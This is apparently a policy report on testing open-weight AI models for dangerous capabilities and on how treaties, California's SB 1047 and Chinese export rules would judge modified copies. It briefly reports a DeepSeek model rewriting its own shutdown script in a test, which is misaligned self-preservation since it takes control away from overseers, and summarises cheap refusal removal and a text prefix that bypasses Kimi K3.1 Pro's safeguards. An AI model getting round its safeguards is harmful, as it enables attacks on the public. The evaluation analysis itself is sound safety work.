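*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* has the best count of these tests. It surveys the documents for ten of 2025's most downloaded open-weight model families, each from a different organisation, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what people could do by tampering with the weights, though six of the ten sets of documents had at least a sentence or two about selecting training data for safety. The documents for several popular image and video generators didn't mention a tampering test.

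If a model's documents don't mention a test, that does not prove the developer didn't run one, and the survey suggests that developers may be running tests without reporting them. It also notes that companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. Some major developers even use legal terms or technical obstacles that make it harder for outsiders to test their safeguards in good faith.

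There seems to be no equivalent count for 2026, so OpenAI may no longer be alone. Developers have the means to compare models. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo in December, it compared Ergo's scores with those of seven other open models, including Mistral Large 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and ran many of the tests on those rivals itself. It also promoted Ergo as a model that customers can adapt with their own data. Worst-case fine-tuning tests the same adaptability, using hazardous data instead of a customer's. It costs more than running a benchmark, but a company that can train a model like Ergo can afford it.

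Z.AI provides the clearest sign of a change. The documents for its GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard covered by the 2025 survey. In November 2026, Z.AI staff contributed to the framework by Tse and colleagues, which treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced adversary could extract from it. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards grows with model size. If so, a test of the released version becomes more misleading as models get larger.

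However, they overstate what such tests can prove when they say that simulated attacks give tighter upper bounds on a model's worst behaviour, because the attacks improve only the lower bound.

Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say whether those evaluations included fine-tuning. A staged release could work well with a worst-case test, because the developer can still withhold the weights if the partners or the fine-tuning reveal something serious.

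### Whether publishing a test is self-incrimination

Under a capability ban, a developer's published worst-case test could be evidence that its own model is banned. Suppose a treaty had set its limit at the expert baseline on the test of written answers about biological threats, assuming a modification budget as large as OpenAI's. Anyone could then have used OpenAI's paper to show that gpt-oss was in breach. The paper would also have been evidence against the three rival open models, whose scores were within the margin of error of the modified gpt-oss's score. If the limit had been 80% on Moonshot's exploit test, the company's announcement would have been evidence against both K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's model.

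A developer that had run no tests would have provided no such evidence. A ban that relied on published results would therefore put the most candid companies at the greatest disadvantage. Other companies would soon publish less, and they might also test less or deliberately test badly. A half-hearted attempt to make a model dangerous usually produces a low score, which looks reassuring to readers who don't know how hard the testers tried.

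This also affects how far a published result can be trusted. A company that faces a ban has no reason to exaggerate its model's dangerous abilities, so an admission that the model crossed the limit would be strong evidence. A reassuring result would be much weaker evidence, especially when the data and training methods are secret. OpenAI sensibly described its methods only in outline and kept the modified weights private to avoid helping attackers, but as a result other laboratories cannot repeat the study exactly. They can still run their own tests on the published gpt-oss. This gives the developer of an open model some reason to be honest, because outsiders may discover a bad result it hid after it is too late to recall the weights.

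How serious the problem is depends on what the ban forbids. The self-replication example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* prohibits developing a self-replicating system as well as deploying one. A company that discovered the ability in a test would already be in breach, even if it kept the weights private. The cyber example prohibits only uncontrolled release, so a company could test its model, find it too dangerous to release, and comply by keeping the weights private. The test would then help the company avoid an offence, which would give it a good reason to test properly.

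Worst-case fine-tuning also complicates a ban on development, because the tester deliberately creates a more dangerous model. If the original is just below the limit, the modified copy may be above it, so the tester could breach the ban by checking for compliance. A treaty would need an exemption for testing, with rules on who may hold the modified weights and when they must destroy them.

Governments could deal with most of these incentives by making the test compulsory. A developer would then be at fault simply for not testing its model, and could no longer plead ignorance. This would fit the burden of proof in the Beijing statement. The rules would have to specify a minimum effort, including the data, computing time and training methods, because a company is unlikely to search hard for a capability it would rather not find. The rules could also spare a developer from punishment if it promptly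 reports a bad result and withholds the weights.

Tse and colleagues propose something close to this for companies' own policies. When a model crosses a red line, its developer suspends the release "pending re-evaluation". This avoids punishing the developer for testing the model, though the developer still loses its release. Re-evaluation also lets the developer retest the model until it gets a lower score. Inspectors should not accept that score unless the developer has changed the model or found a fault in the first test.

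## Tests of released open-weight models by governments and outside researchers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can repeat the developer's tests and run the ones it skipped. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, have both published tests of companies' open models. In 2026 they examined several of the strongest Chinese models. Because they had the weights, they could have removed the models' refusals or fine-tuned the models on hazardous material, but their published results come from models with their safety training intact.

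### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, so they tested the model before outsiders could download it. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their usual cyber tests.

One of these, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for lesser results, such as crashing the program. The highest result is full code execution, where the attacker can make V8 run any code they choose.

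The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 tries | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

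The US average of 76% comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking in June, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack.

The US models were closed, and the agencies tested them with their system-level safeguards, such as filters on answers, switched off. These safeguards are on when the public uses the models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so refusals probably had little effect on the comparison.

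How far K3 trails US models depends on which ones it is compared with. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated two weeks earlier, gives ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. K3's 32% is not far below the first two. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that report and 24% in the joint one, perhaps because the set-up changed.

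K3's failure to achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws also doesn't rule out that ability. If it could fully exploit 7% of flaws like these, it would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. The choice of target matters even more. According to scores Constantin reported, the same model solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, though those targets may have been easier than V8. A ban on models that can "write working exploits" would therefore need to specify which software the exploits must work against.

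The single complete attack is the most important result for a ban. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. If one attempt in ten succeeds, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built a route through it. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block later ones.

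### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI also published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability. Testers gave 70 short tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with five attempts at each task, and ran the models on simulated networks including The Last Ones. They then looked for earlier closed models with similar results and counted the months between the releases.

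| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's model scored below a seven-month-old model that had itself been behind the best closed models at hacking, so its lag on that network was longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also notes that a model can stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

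AISI did not try any special methods to bring out the open models' best performance, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Two results offer some evidence that the underestimate was small. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, its scores on professional-level puzzles barely improved. However, AISI's higher token limit only gave the models more time to work, so it doesn't show how much changing their weights would help. And gpt-oss was a 2025 model that often mishandled its tools, so a more capable model might learn more from the same training.

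DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused the short tasks, mainly those that required working out how a program functions from its finished code. The testers asked again a few times, so refusals were a minor obstacle, at least in these cyber tests.

AISI's cost figures are relevant to how a treaty should set a modification budget. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. A test accounts for this advantage if it gives every model the same amount of money rather than the same number of attempts.

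A gap in months can help inspectors plan, but it does not show whether a model has reached a banned level of ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an equally capable open model would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. K3 had not matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by July. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, and neither government seems to have published a comparable score for it.

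### The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro

Governments and developers can reach very different conclusions about the same weights. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading US models. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and put it about eight months behind.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of which were not public. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2. An earlier CAISI evaluation of three older DeepSeek models, which NIST announced, had also mixed public and private tests.

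| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

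DeepSeek's model roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the two private tests. That could happen if its training data included published questions or close copies of them. But it also trailed by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI describes as public, so neither the secrecy of two tests nor memorised answers can account for the whole disagreement. A simpler explanation is that the model is weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions.

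The choice and weighting of the tests probably explain more of it. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek's model did badly in hacking and abstract reasoning, which had one benchmark each. It did well in mathematics, but the three mathematics benchmarks together counted as only one field. CAISI had fixed the benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen tests because the model failed them. A developer could still reasonably argue for other weights.

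To combine the results, CAISI used a method from exam statistics. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

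This is a reasonable way to compare models in general, but a poor way to enforce a red line. A capability ban concerns one ability, and a single overall score cannot show that a model is good at mathematics but bad at hacking. Even DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking puzzles is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of them and used the statistical method to predict the results for the rest.

A ban would strengthen the case for secret tests, because a developer could train its model to fail published questions, whereas today it might train on them to raise the model's score. But an accused developer would want to see the evidence, especially if a rival government had collected it. The testers could deposit a sealed copy of the questions with a neutral body before the test and open it after the verdict. They would then need new questions for the next case, which would be expensive for tests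 as elaborate as PortBench.

### Downloading a model without changing it

CAISI made some use of open weights. It downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it controlled, so their developers could not see its questions, add filters or swap in another model during the test. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly.

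CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that a small change in set-up can affect scores. The developer, Z.AI, recommended a prompt for mathematics questions that asks for an explanation, an answer and a statement of confidence. CAISI used this prompt and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Under a ban, a developer would have no reason to tell inspectors which prompt works best.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which gave it up to 300 turns to build an attack. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on whether a request sounds malicious. A ban on behaviour that relied on the 30 requests would have missed the lack of refusals on ExploitBench.

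In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the US models did and gave more detail. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the results show that the model was more willing to discuss dangerous biology, but not how much it knew. Published prompts meant to get around its refusals often made its answers less detailed, so a tester who relied on them could have underestimated its knowledge.

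CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It acknowledged that people can remove refusals from open-weight models and called its results a lower bound on how easily the model could be misused.

The security company Irregular also tested a downloaded model, running Kimi K3 on its own equipment for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 became the first open-weight model to solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test at the end of 2025, and the first closed models solved a challenge in early 2026. On FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find new flaws in real targets, K3 made progress but did not complete any of the tasks.

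Irregular's results support the joint government finding that K3 can link many steps into one attack. They are less consistent with K3's score of zero in the government tests for full code execution in a browser engine, since Irregular lists browser exploitation among the skills K3 used to solve its shorter tasks. Those tasks had limited scope, and K3 often adapted attacks that other people had published. Whether a test finds that a model can attack browsers could depend on how much of the work the task leaves to the model.

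### Removing refusals from a large open model

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) made more use of open weights than the government tests did. Its researchers spent under $500 and about ten hours to cut an earlier Moonshot model's refusal rate from 100% to 5%, leaving its capabilities nearly intact. In *TamperBench*, by contrast, some attacks that removed refusals from smaller models also ruined their capabilities.

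Five hundred dollars is at most 1/2,000 of the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its adversary. Almost any modification budget that a treaty might set would cover it. An inspector therefore has little reason to accept a low score that a model got by refusing. The modification also doesn't teach the model anything hazardous, so the developer could hardly blame the tester for what the model knows afterwards.

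Many people don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. The publication Transformer reported in November 2026 that thousands of models with their safeguards removed were available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Inspectors could test these copies too, but whoever made them may have damaged them or trained them on new material. A high score would then show what the copy can do, but not how much of that ability came from the original.

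Testers can sometimes get past refusals without changing the weights. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they added the same short text to every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and published their findings five days after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Their test measured the safeguards and does not replace a test of how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

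A provider's filters can also make a model look safer online than it is when people run it themselves. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. The test shows what the model tended to do more than what it could do at its best. But it is relevant to the proposed red line against systems that nobody can shut down, and the lower figure would mislead anyone deciding whether to release the weights.

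About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. The company will compare each candidate for release with the strongest available open model and with leading closed models. Requiring separate approvals is sensible, because permission to run a model behind filters should not count as permission to publish it without them.

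### What these tests could establish under a ban

The following table compares how far each group of testers went.

| Testers | Model | How they ran it | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Before the weights were public | No changes to the weights |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not through the developers' own services | No special elicitation |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | On its own servers | Developer's recommended settings |
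| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | On its own servers | Refusals left in place |
| Irregular | Kimi K3 | On its own equipment | No reported changes |
| Kimi K2.5 researchers | Kimi K2.5 | With the weights | Removed most refusals |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, their company's own model | With the weights | Removed refusals and trained it on hazardous tasks |

No government appears to have published a worst-case fine-tuning test of a rival country's model. AISI has the expertise, since one of its teams does safety research that requires access to weights. Governments may have run such tests in secret, which would keep dangerous results from attackers but would not give other countries evidence they could check. Cost may also explain the lack of published tests, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and fine-tuning a model takes considerably more computing hardware than running it.

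Even so, the existing tests could prove some breaches. Suppose a treaty banned any model that can complete The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Black-box access was enough to show that K3 could do this before its weights were public, with its safety training in place. Moonshot could not argue that fine-tuning had taught K3 the skill, and a recording of the successful attempt would show each step.

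Moonshot would have a better defence if the treaty instead used the wording of the Beijing statement, which concerns autonomous attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Results from an undefended simulated network with a deliberate weakness are not good evidence that K3 could carry out such an attack on a real company. Better access to the weights would not settle this dispute. The testers would need more realistic networks, defended by people or software, and the parties would need to agree beforehand which simulated attacks count as serious.

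The tests could not show that any of these models lacked a banned capability. If that capability were full code execution on at least one of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, K3's score of zero would show only that one group of testers had failed to elicit it from a model they could not modify. They could have tested a modified copy once the weights were public. They updated their assessment on 12 August, about two weeks after Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights, but it still includes no such results.

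Even without fine-tuning, two tests could disagree about whether a model with a score close to a threshold complies. If the limit on ExploitBench had been 23%, GLM-5.2 would have complied in CAISI's report, where it scored 21%, and breached the limit in the joint assessment, where it scored 24%. Both reports appeared in the same month, and CAISI worked on both. A treaty would have to specify the software around the model, the number of turns and the scoring method, or set a margin large enough to cover such differences.

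None of the government tests described here would support a finding about biological weapons. The K3 assessment and the AISI study covered only hacking, and the DeepSeek evaluation covered general science. The GLM-5.2 report included sensitive biological questions but did not grade the answers for accuracy.

Even a perfect test can prevent a release only if it is finished before the weights are published. The K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights, so finding a clear breach could still have stopped the release. To run a worst-case test in time to prevent a release, inspectors would have to get the weights from the developer, just as they would for a closed model.

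## How laws and treaties count what something could be turned into

An inspector might fine-tune an open-weight model and find that the altered copy can do something a treaty forbids. Under *C*(*M*, *B*), that result counts against the original model if the changes were within the budget *B*. Judges and diplomats would need this rule in legal language, but no capability ban yet provides it. The closest texts are a Californian bill that never became law, Chinese export controls still in draft, and a treaty proposed by researchers. Their drafters chose to judge different things: the model as released, the model after a limited amount of further change, or the purpose it serves.

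### California's limit on later changes

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill's drafters had to decide how much someone could change a model before its original developer stopped being responsible for the result.

The bill applied to "covered models", which the law firm Pillsbury describes as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million. The developer's duties extended to the model's derivatives, which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning. According to another law firm, Foley (2024), a fine-tuned copy was also a derivative if the fine-tuning took less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In the final version of the bill, fine-tuning that took at least that many operations and cost more than $10 million produced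 a new covered model.

A developer could not release a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a catastrophe. A copy fine-tuned less than the limit was legally a version of the original, so a test on that copy would have been relevant evidence. The test alone would not have proved a violation, because a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. The court might have asked how likely anyone was to repeat the tester's work.

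The limit allowed enormous changes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so 3 × 10²⁵ operations could train a model that uses a trillion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. That is nine times the text O'Brien and colleagues used to train their models from scratch. The $10 million condition was also generous, since it exceeded even the budget of OpenAI's hypothetical adversary.

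With 5 trillion tokens, a tester could teach a model a great deal, as well as bring out what it already knew. If a developer had carefully filtered virology out of the training data and someone then taught the model virology from specialist papers, the retrained copy would still have been a derivative. A limit on work makes more sense for a disabled machine, because anyone who can repair it in a few hours must have started with most of a working machine. For a model, a count of operations does not distinguish between restoring a capability and teaching a new one.

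The cost condition was added later. An analysis by a California Assembly committee describes an earlier version with the same limit on operations and no dollar figure. With the dollar figure, the amount of computation needed to create a new covered model could rise as computing got cheaper. At the price implied by the bill's main definition, $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, reaching the fine-tuning limit would have cost $30 million, so the $10 million condition made no difference. If the price fell to a tenth of that, $10 million would buy 10²⁶ operations. Somebody could then use as much computation to fine-tune a model as the smallest covered model had needed for its entire training, without creating a new covered model. A state agency could have revised the definition from 2027.

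Another early draft was closer to a capability ban. According to the California Senate's analysis, the draft's definition of a "hazardous capability" covered helping to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered a model doing that much damage on its own through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, and other threats of similar severity. The definition included capabilities that would appear only after fine-tuning or other changes, so a demonstration on a modified copy could have counted directly against the original model.

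That draft also used an unusual baseline. A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The comparison was with having no covered model at all, so a developer could not have excused a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous covered model that people had already downloaded. This would have prevented much of the gradual drift that Wallace and colleagues feared. But the baseline would still have included models just below the computation threshold, which improve every year.

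*SB 1047* also partly protected testers by exempting uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a covered model, so a company could have fine-tuned its own model to be harmful in a private test. Foley noted in July 2024 that the bill did not mention private or non-profit use, which left its effect on in-house models unclear. A ban on development would have to cover in-house models, and its testing exemption would need firmer limits than the word "reasonable".

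Prosecutors could have examined more than the weights. The bill would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and to let the state's Attorney General see it. The developer of an open-weight model could have had to keep the protocol indefinitely.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The state news agency's website, 新华网 (Xinhua), carries the official text in *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the new catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

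China's draft revision of its technology export catalogue would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce's reasons, given in 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), were that attackers could use the malware technology against critical infrastructure, military industry and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it.

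Publishing the weights of a listed model would count as an export. The ministry includes open-sourcing among the kinds of AI export that qualify for measures such as an automatic licence, which it expects to grant almost as soon as a company files. This seems to be how it works in practice. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that, according to a state-media account on 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The registration form has fields for the recipient, the destination and the intended use, but a company cannot know any of these when anyone can download the model.

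The ministry did not explain how the automatic licence fits with the prohibition on malware technology. Automatically licensing prohibited exports would make the prohibition pointless, so the licence presumably applies only to restricted technologies. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model that can write malware counts as malware technology. If it does, China could be forbidding the release of its own best open models. The ministry says that it wants to encourage open-source AI and that most AI technology will remain free to export, which suggests that the prohibition is meant for specialised tools. If so, a company could lawfully publish a general model that somebody abroad then fine-tunes into a malware generator. Export controls normally apply to what crosses the border at the time it crosses, so a later demonstration that an altered copy can write malware would not make the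 original export unlawful.

Some private transfers would face closer scrutiny than publication. A company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers is exporting it and may need a full licence, but it can get an automatic one if it publishes the same weights. Offering the model abroad through an app or a programming interface is not an export. This suits a government that wants to keep control of valuable technology while supporting open-source developers. It offers little protection against misuse, because anyone, including the foreign customer, can get a published model.

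Technology that is already public through open-sourcing or academic papers is exempt. This exemption is realistic because no government can recall published technology, but in a capability ban it would reward a developer for publishing before inspectors finished their tests. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A ban meant to prevent harm could not drop items so easily, because a method for making a pathogen can remain dangerous long after it stops being new.

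### Size, performance and purpose in the Chinese draft

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣 [Rong Zhihui], 2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the proposed thresholds. A large model would be restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked among the ten most capable in the world.

All three conditions apply to the model as it stands. Anyone can count the parameters of a published model, but its weights don't show how much computation went into training it. A model's rank depends on what other companies release, so a model could leave the top ten without changing. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit, but Rong places it in the top ten. The restrictions don't apply to it because its full weights are already public.

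Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) describes it as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which puts it above the proposed size limit. It was also not yet public, so Moonshot probably had to register its release. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data, but that would not have exempted the release, because none of the three conditions depends on such removal.

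The limits for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, are much closer to a capability ban. They would restrict an agent's planning technology if it could break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of the steps. If success at each step were independent, an agent with a 90% success rate per step would finish all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Officials would also need to specify the tasks and the software around the agent.

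A separate limit would cover agents that plan far ahead or work in groups, make very fast decisions for at least ten units, and outperform 90% of people at standard strategy games. Rong classes this as a control on military technology, but points out that some Chinese game-playing systems already beat nearly all top professionals. Because a threshold based only on ability can cover harmless products as well as weapons, officials might have to review the decision-making software behind these systems, even though the games themselves can be exported freely.

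The outright prohibition on exporting agents also depends on purpose. It applies only if an agent performs above the set limits and is specially or mainly for use in critical infrastructure, defence, core government work or similarly sensitive areas. This test could work for a system that a company builds for one customer. It would work badly for an open-weight model, because the publisher does not know who its users are or what most of them do with it. Purpose is also easier to infer from physical materials, since a factory with far more of a chemical than it needs gives grounds for suspicion. A model's owner can copy it at almost no cost, so the number of copies is weak evidence of what they are for. Even if nearly everyone used a model to build websites, one person could still use it for a serious attack.

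### A draft treaty that counts computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes limiting the computation used to train AI, which does not require anyone to measure what a model can do. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

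This means inspectors do not have to search for the best prompt or fine-tuning method. If a laboratory brought out a frightening ability in a modified copy, that would not show whether the developer had broken the limit, and neither would examining the weights.

Under the agreement, a model's legality would depend more on when it was trained than on what it can do, so a new model that matched gpt-oss could be illegal while gpt-oss stayed legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss and about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1. No one could lawfully train either from scratch, but people could presumably keep using both because the agreement is meant to preserve access to existing AI.

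Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and that better algorithms and data let developers achieve more with the same amount. They therefore set the limits low and would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

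A treaty of this kind could prevent new models from being trained, but a capability ban would also need to prevent harmful changes to existing open models, and the treaty could do almost nothing about those. The agreement would allow up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would be a serious obstacle to training a large new model in secret. But the longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the same chips could complete in under half an hour. That is also far below the 10²² operations at which monitoring begins.

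### Scientific support for worst-case tests

A rule that takes later changes to a model into account needs an agreed way to test for them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for one. It is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For open-weight models, the priorities include testing for worst-case misuse before release, partly by deliberately retraining the model to cause harm. The section on cyber misuse calls this retraining "malicious fine-tuning", the term OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

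Bengio and colleagues stress that the consensus is a scientific document, not a policy document, so it does not oblige any developer to run the test. In a dispute, however, an accused company would find it harder to dismiss malicious fine-tuning as a trick invented by a rival government when researchers from its own country had endorsed the method.

Parties that agree on the method may still disagree about how much retraining is fair. The consensus also calls for ways to remove dangerous knowledge durably, and for tests to confirm that others cannot easily retrain it into the model. A treaty would have to define "easily" with a number. Bengio and colleagues say research is still needed on two related tasks, setting practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and defining red lines clearly enough to apply them.

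### One demonstration under different rules

A hypothetical open-weight model has 2.5 trillion parameters, and its training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It contains little information about malware. A laboratory spends $2 million fine-tuning it, and the altered copy writes malware that keeps changing itself to avoid detection. In the table, each set of rules is assumed to be in force and to apply to the model.

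| Rule | Would the test count against the original? |
|---|---|
| Early draft of SB 1047 | Yes, if the malware could cause harm on the scale in the definition and would be much harder to make without a covered model |
| Final version of SB 1047 | Yes, as evidence of risk, because the altered copy is a derivative |
| China's limits on large models | No, but the original is restricted anyway because of its size |
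| China's prohibition on malware technology | Probably not, if it covers only specialised tools |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | No, but the original is illegal if its training began after the limits took effect |

The demonstration carries much weight only under the Californian texts, because only they hold the first developer responsible for what others could do with a model. A capability ban on open weights needs a similar rule. If inspectors judged models only as released, a developer could comply just by adding refusals, and a test based on purpose would let almost every general-purpose model pass.

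California's limit restricted how much computation could go into a derivative, but a treaty would also need to restrict what the derivative could learn. It could allow extensive fine-tuning on harmless text, along with a small, fixed set of hazardous examples that inspectors keep sealed until the test. A model whose training data had been filtered well would be much more likely to pass than one that had been trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge. Developers would therefore have a reason to filter their data, which Bengio and colleagues consider the safeguard hardest to remove after release.

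Governments worried about attackers who have their own data could add a second test with a much larger budget. A high score on this test would justify delaying the release while officials compared the model with others already available, but would be a poor reason to find the developer in breach.

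## Whether a breach is easier to prove against open models than closed ones

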